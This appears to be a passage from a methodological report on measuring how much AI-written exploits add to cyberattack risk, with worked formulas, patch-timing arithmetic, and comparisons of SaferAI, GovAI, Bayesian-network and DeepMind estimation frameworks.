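The obvious test is to compare attacks before and after capable AI models arrived. The trouble is that AI also helps people find more flaws, patch them faster and detect more attacks. Suppose that between two years the following changes occur, with invented numbers:

| Change | Effect on the number of exploited flaws recorded |
|---|---|
| AI finds more flaws, so disclosures double | × 2 |
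| AI-written exploits make attackers likelier to use any given flaw | × 1.2 |
| Faster patching makes them less likely to | × 0.7 |
| Better detection catches more of the exploitation | × 1.1 |

Together these multiply the count by 1.85, although in this example AI-written exploits raised exploitation by 20%. Anyone who credits the whole change to attackers' use of AI will report an 85% rise. Anyone who looks at the exploited share will see an 8% fall (1.2 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.92) and may conclude that AI made no difference to attackers.

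The choice of baseline determines whether the doubled disclosures should count. Without AI, most of those extra flaws would still exist but be unknown. An estimate of what attackers gain from AI-written exploits should hold disclosures fixed, while an estimate of AI's overall effect on the number of attacks should include both the extra disclosures and the faster patching.

Changes in record-keeping add to the problem, because a catalogue can grow quickly just by adding a few good sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its own decoys, and CISA's catalogue included only 12 of those 61.

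### Comparing flaws by exploit availability

A better test uses the fact that AI-written exploits should matter most where no public exploit exists. Researchers would sort flaws by whether a working exploit was public two days after disclosure, since about half of the exploits that ever appear are out by then. They would leave out flaws already under attack at that point, follow the rest for 90 days and compare the change in the two groups. For example:

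| | Before capable AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public exploit | 100 of 50,000 exploited (0.2%) | 300 of 100,000 (0.3%) | × 1.5 |
| Working public exploit | 100 of 500 exploited (20%) | 120 of 500 (24%) | × 1.2 |

Better detection, more reporting or busier attackers should raise both rows. If they raise both by the same factor, dividing one change by the other removes them:

*1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25*

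The remaining 25% is an estimate of how much AI-written exploits increased exploitation of flaws without public code. Even with this many flaws, the estimate would be imprecise, mainly because so few of them were exploited. Expressed as a ratio, the margin of error would run from about 0.9 to 1.7, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

The comparison could also be biased in either direction. AI makes it easier to publish exploits, so the flaws most attractive to attackers may move into the group with public code. The flaws left in the other group would then be less attractive, which would hide an effect. Matching similar flaws, as in the study of publication proposed earlier, would reduce this bias. Detection may also improve more for flaws without public code, if defenders now use AI to write detection rules directly from patches. That would look like an effect even if there were none, so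 the study should apply equally good rules to stored traffic from both periods.

AI can also help attackers who already have a public exploit, as PaperCut shows. The factor of 1.2 might therefore include some of AI's effect, and dividing by it would then remove that part too. Counting each flaw's victims, as well as the flaws themselves, would help reveal AI's effect. Attacks in the first two days need a separate hourly count, because AI may save the most time then.

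Much of the necessary data already exists. Mosk's study recorded both public exploit code and exploitation, though someone would have to test the code and check the dates. There is also a small baseline for 2025. According to longform.social, 39 of that year's vulnerabilities were linked to ransomware, and a third of them, as mentioned earlier, had no public or commercial exploit, which is about 13. If 40 ransomware-linked vulnerabilities had no such exploit in 2026, and the number with public exploits had hardly changed, it would be hard to argue that a lack of exploits had never held ransomware groups back.

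## Calculating and reporting the marginal risk

Suppose that releasing a working exploit for a flaw would multiply the attacks on it by M. An AI model that builds the same exploit on request has a smaller effect, because only the attackers who use the model get the code. Let s be the chance that the model produces a working exploit, and let a be the share of attackers who can and will use it. For flaws that have no public exploit, the model's effect is then roughly

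*proportional rise in attacks = s · a · (M − 1)*

The formula uses M − 1 because attacks that were already happening don't count as added.

Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test, so s is 8/21, or about 0.38. Nobody has a good figure for a, so take 0.1. If each of the 21 flaws draws 100 attacks a month, there are 2,100 in all. With M = 15, publishing an exploit would add 1,400 attacks per flaw, and a tenth of the attackers would account for 140 of them. Over eight flaws that makes 1,120 extra attacks, a rise of 53%. Other values of M give very different answers:

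| M | Where the value comes from | Rise in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Kenna Security's comparison of exploited flaws with and without public code | 53% |
| 5 | Kenna Security's comparison of the same flaws before and after a release | 15% |
| 2 | A modest causal effect, for illustration | 4% |
| 1 | Publication has no effect | 0% |

The answer therefore depends mainly on the causal value of M. If flaws with public code draw more attacks only because they are in popular software, M is close to 1, and the number of attacks hardly changes however good the model is. The small sample behind s matters less. With 21 flaws, s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.59, which would change the 53% to between 29% and 83%.

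The share a deserves as much attention as M because doubling either one doubles the result. None of the tests described earlier measured a, which could be close to zero for a closed model with strong safeguards and much higher for a free agent that beginners can install.

The baseline affects the calculation through s. For the Firefox flaws in the same test, s is 8/18 if the baseline has no AI, but could be as low as 6/18 if it includes Opus 4.8.

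### What the formula leaves out

Like the event study, the formula multiplies existing attacks, so it gives zero added risk for flaws that nobody attacks yet. Those flaws need a separate estimate of how much AI raises the chance that attackers will start using them.

It also covers only flaws without public code. In Kenna Security's data, these accounted for about 11% of exploitation activity, so a 53% rise in attacks on them would raise all attacks by only about 6%. AI's effect on the other flaws needs its own term:

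*rise in all attacks = w · s · a · (M − 1) + (1 − w) · u*

Here w is the share of attacks that target flaws without public exploit code, and u is the increase in attacks that AI causes on flaws with public code, for instance by repairing bad exploits or running more attacks at once. With M = 2 and w = 0.11, the first term is 0.4%. If u is 5%, the second term is 4.5%. AI could therefore add more attacks on flaws with public exploits than on flaws without them, even if it helps each attacker using a public exploit only a little.

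### Adding the timing

Early attacks reach more unpatched systems. If owners patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days, the share still unpatched after t days is 0.5^(t/30). This share is 95% on day 2 and 50% on day 30, so the same number of attacks does about 1.9 times as much damage on day 2 as on day 30.

If existing attacks come on day 30 and the AI's extra attacks come on day 2, a 53% rise in attacks increases total damage by 102%, and a 4% rise increases it by about 7%. Damage can increase even when M = 1 and the number of attacks stays the same, because about 3.8% of the attacks (s · a) come four weeks sooner and do 91% more damage each, which increases the total by about 3.5%.

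The patching speed is an assumption, and real speeds vary widely. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research centre GovAI, cite data from 2008–14 in which half of users took about 100 days to install a patch. They also cite the attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, when owners had patched 80% of servers after 10 days and more than 92% after 23. The advantage of attacking early depends heavily on this speed:

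| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Unpatched on day 2 | Unpatched on day 30 | Damage on day 2 relative to day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 82% | 5% | 16 times |
| 30 days | 95% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 100 days | 99% | 81% | 1.2 times |

Fast patching makes an early exploit more valuable relative to a late one, although it leaves fewer victims overall. Patching also slows over time. If patching of Exchange servers had continued at the pace of the first ten days, fewer than 3% would have been open to attack on day 23, but the true figure may have been nearly 8%. A good estimate therefore uses separate patching speeds for fast and slow organisations.

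### Where the comparison with publication breaks down

Publishing an exploit gives it to every attacker, but it also warns defenders, who write detection rules and hurry to patch. When an attacker privately gets an exploit from an AI model, defenders get no such warning. M therefore combines the increase in risk from giving attackers the exploit with the decrease from warning defenders, whereas the private exploit only increases risk.

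Suppose a public exploit would multiply break-ins by ten if defenders did nothing, but their response reduces this to four. Data from past releases would then give M = 4. If a tenth of attackers use a model that always succeeds, and defenders don't notice, the formula predicts a 30% rise in break-ins (0.1 × 3), while the real rise is 90% (0.1 × 9). If every attacker used the model and defenders still didn't notice, break-ins would rise tenfold, compared with fourfold after publication. The publication effect is therefore not a strict upper limit on what AI can add.

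The history of EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, shows how much secrecy can matter. The US National Security Agency used it for at least five years. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, after the agency warned it, and a hacking group leaked the exploit a month later. North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm on May 12, and Russia used it in NotPetya on June 27. About 400 million systems were vulnerable before the patch. Anyone who had privately built the same exploit by then could have attacked all of them, whereas the two worms came after many owners had patched.

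Halstead and Righetti give two possible reasons why the worms followed the leak. The two states may have lacked exploits this good, or they may have had some but were saving them for spying, and used the leaked one because it would soon stop working anyway. If the second reason is right, part of the effect of publication comes from an exploit losing its value as a secret. An AI-built exploit keeps that value, so its owner has a reason to hold it back, unless AI makes replacements so easy to build that there is no point in saving one.

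The comparison can also overstate AI's effect, because public exploit code changes attacks in ways that a private exploit doesn't. People improve the public code and package it into tools like Metasploit, and attackers know that rivals will soon reach the same targets. The formula is best suited to a quick first estimate for AI that only writes exploits.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Larger risk models follow an attack through to the damage it does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. The scenarios range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state, and each uses the same equation:

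*yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

Small changes add up quickly because the factors multiply. If AI raised each factor by 20%, damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The chance of success is also a product, because Murray and colleagues split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that the attack fails if any step fails. Their baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They estimated it from case studies and government and industry figures, mostly covering the previous two or three years, and an outside expert reviewed each scenario.

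To estimate what AI adds, the researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI that could solve a particular test task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of capture-the-flag exercises and the other of real vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every factor thousands of times, then turned the estimates into a range of yearly damage.

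With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell for espionage by a leading state and for ransomware against large firms. Part of that fall comes from the method, because some baseline estimates included a small chance of very high values, while Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges. This lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same. In the one scenario that both human experts and Claude estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large.

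In the results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk, partly because Claude expected fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back. That finding already looks doubtful, because extra attempts seem to have been AI's biggest contribution in the PaperCut campaign.

The equation has no separate factor for public exploits, so it doesn't distinguish flaws with public code from flaws without it. The baseline includes public exploits indirectly, since past attackers used whatever code they could find. Murray and colleagues also left out AI safeguards and any new response from defenders, which pushes their estimates up, but AI has improved a great deal since they made them. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

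### GovAI's worm model

Halstead and Righetti study one kind of attack in depth, a worm that destroys or encrypts data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. They argue that the hardest part of making one is what they call an elite exploit, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine with at least administrator privileges, needs no action by the victim, and works on more than 10 million systems.

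They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to leading states. For each class they multiply the chance that it could launch such a worm by the chance that it would want to. If the result for class 1 is p₁, and so on, then

*expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack*

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. If only two classes posed a risk, with chances of 10% and 20%, that chance would be 28%. A worm that did $10 billion of damage would then have an expected cost of $2.8 billion.

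In the baseline scenario, AI does not improve further after the survey, which began in July 2025. In the comparison scenario, an open-weight model without safeguards lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) answered the first round of questions. The modeled increase in damage from the first major worm is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

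Respondents also estimated the yearly damage from all such worms directly, and their median answers were much higher:

| | Baseline | With the AI | Added damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | $52 billion | 4.5 |
| Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | $23 billion | 3.3 |

Halstead and Righetti find these baselines implausible because major worms have done only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. Applying the respondents' ratios to that figure gives $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion of added damage, which is within the model's range. The two methods agree fairly well on how much AI multiplies the risk but disagree about the baseline, which a reader couldn't tell from the $52 billion alone.

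This model treats public exploits as evidence, not as a variable. The main evidence is the EternalBlue leak, which is mixed on whether lacking an exploit is what holds attackers back. Two states launched destructive worms within about ten weeks of the leak, which suggests that they had lacked only the exploit. But anyone could download it, and no criminal or hobbyist produced a worm as damaging. AI that writes only the exploit might therefore not enable a beginner to launch such an attack.

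The median forecasts have AI of this kind arriving around 2030, a date Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative. They couldn't rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos would meet their condition. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos, but it would take a trial with real people to find out whether a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could build an elite exploit with it.

### Bayesian networks for thresholds

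A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. SaferAI's scenarios are simple examples. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using larger networks to estimate the probability that an AI model has crossed a risk threshold.

The network's starting probabilities are the baseline. When someone enters new evidence, such as a test result, the probabilities change throughout the network. This makes it easy to keep an estimate current, but the baseline also changes unless someone saves the original version for comparison.

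Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, where public exploits play no part. But a network can include them as one more variable. Take the invented success rates from the two-by-two trial: 2% without an exploit and 60% with one for people who have no AI, and 30% and 65% for people who do. The average then depends on how many flaws have a working public exploit:

| Flaws with a working public exploit | Success without AI | Success with AI | AI adds |
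|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 31.8% | 27 points |
| 90% | 54.2% | 61.5% | 7 points |

Analysts can also reason backwards from a break-in to its likely cause. In the first row, 61% of break-ins without AI involve a flaw with a public exploit, but only 10% of those with AI do. If investigators found that the real share had hardly changed, at least one of the probabilities in the network would be wrong. Such checks matter because most of the probabilities will come from expert opinion.

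Another approach is to measure only the attacker's costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) identify the most expensive stages of seven typical attacks and propose measuring how much AI cuts the cost of each stage. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of their 50 challenges, which were unpublished so that the AI couldn't have seen the answers in training. Costs are easier to measure than damage, but predicting how many attacks a lower cost would lead to still requires a model of how attackers behave.

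The four approaches differ in what they compare AI with:

| Approach | Baseline | Do public exploits enter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Negligible help from AI | Only through records of past attacks | Yearly damage in each scenario |
| Halstead and Righetti | No AI progress after the 2025 survey | As evidence, from the EternalBlue leak | Yearly damage from worms |
| Jackson and colleagues | The network's starting probabilities | Not in the phishing example, but they could | Chance of crossing a threshold |
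| Rodriguez and colleagues | People and tools without AI | Only if the tools include them | Cut in the attacker's costs |

### How to enter the gains to defenders

AI also helps defenders, but subtracting that help as a single average can hide which organisations are harmed. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks on every organisation and halves the success rate against those that use it for defence. If 40% of organisations do so, total harm is 2 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.6 times what it was. Harm to the organisations that use AI for defence is unchanged, while harm to the rest doubles.

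Organisations differ in how quickly they patch. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run old software and are slow to patch. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They argue that many trailing-edge organisations have been relatively safe only because attackers had too few skilled people to bother with them. If so, cheap AI labour removes that protection, and better defences at Google or Microsoft restore only part of it.

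The report should also say when each change in risk is expected. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to increase the risk from worms for the first few weeks or months, because it speeds up writing exploits and patches more than it speeds up installing the patches. Defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software that AI has checked replaces older versions. If risk rose by 60% for three months and then fell to 20% below its old level for nine, the average change over the year would be zero, so a report that gave only the yearly figure would omit the three months of higher risk.

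Only defences that depend on the AI in question count as its benefits. If a hospital would have bought a rival's patching tool anyway, the tool is present both with and without the AI, so it doesn't affect the marginal risk. If the timing calculation already includes faster patching, subtracting it again as a defensive gain would count it twice.

### A reporting template

A report should give its inputs as well as its result, so that a reader who disagrees with one of them can replace it. This example describes an invented model, but its value for s is the one from the Windows test:

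| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and baseline | Releasing model X in January 2027, compared with not releasing it |
| Attackers | People with some programming skill, $2,000 per flaw and full access to the model |
| Flaws | 21 patched Windows flaws; testers ran all the public code and found no working exploit |
| s | 0.38 (range 0.24 to 0.6); the best existing model scored 0 |
| a | 0.1 (0.02 to 0.5); a guess, with no trial behind it |
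| M | 3 (1.4 to 11); from attacks before and after past releases |
| Timing | Exploits available on day 2 instead of day 30; separate results for fast and slow patchers |
| Defence | No gain in the first three months; later gains listed by type of organisation |
| Result | Attacks on these flaws rise by about 8% (under 1% to almost 80%) |
| Left out | Help with the rest of the attack; flaws that already have public exploits |
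| Check | Compare attacks on flaws with and without public exploits after a year |

Combining the ranges for the three guesses gives a 90% range of about 0.7% to 78% for the rise, if their errors are independent and each range covers 90% of the possibilities. Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together gives a wider range, 0.2% to 300%, but the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

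The same calculation gives about a 20% chance that the rise is more than 25%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating results this way, as the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount, because a company or regulator can compare it directly with a limit. The paper also points out that definite numbers are easier to check. If an estimate predicts ten times as much damage and the next year's figures show no change, the estimate needs correcting.

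### Common faults and how to spot them

Several of these faults appear in the AI developers' own thresholds, which Jackson and colleagues criticise for vague wording, unclear baselines and pass-or-fail cut-offs.

| Fault | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|
| No baseline | Words such as "meaningful uplift", with nothing to say compared with what |
| Moving baseline | Each report compares a model with the last one, and nobody adds up the increases |
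| Correlation treated as cause | The publication effect comes from comparing flaws with and without code at a single time |
| Every PoC counted as an exploit | A large share of flaws have "public exploits", but nobody ran the code |
| "They could have downloaded it" | The argument rests on one famous flaw, and most of the flaws in question have no public exploit |
| Ability treated as uplift | An AI agent worked alone, and no group tried the same tasks without AI |
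| Everyone assumed to use the AI | There is no estimate of a |
| No clear effect treated as no effect | A small trial, with no margin of error |
| Defence averaged out | One figure for all defenders, with no dates |

A claim can have several of these faults at once. Someone might argue that an AI model exploited 8 of 21 flaws, that flaws with public exploits get 15 times as many attacks, and that attacks on such flaws will therefore rise by 533% (8/21 × 14). That would be true only if every attacker used the model. If a tenth of them do, the rise is 53%. The argument also treats a correlation as a cause. If publication only doubles attacks, and a tenth of attackers use the model, the rise is 4%.
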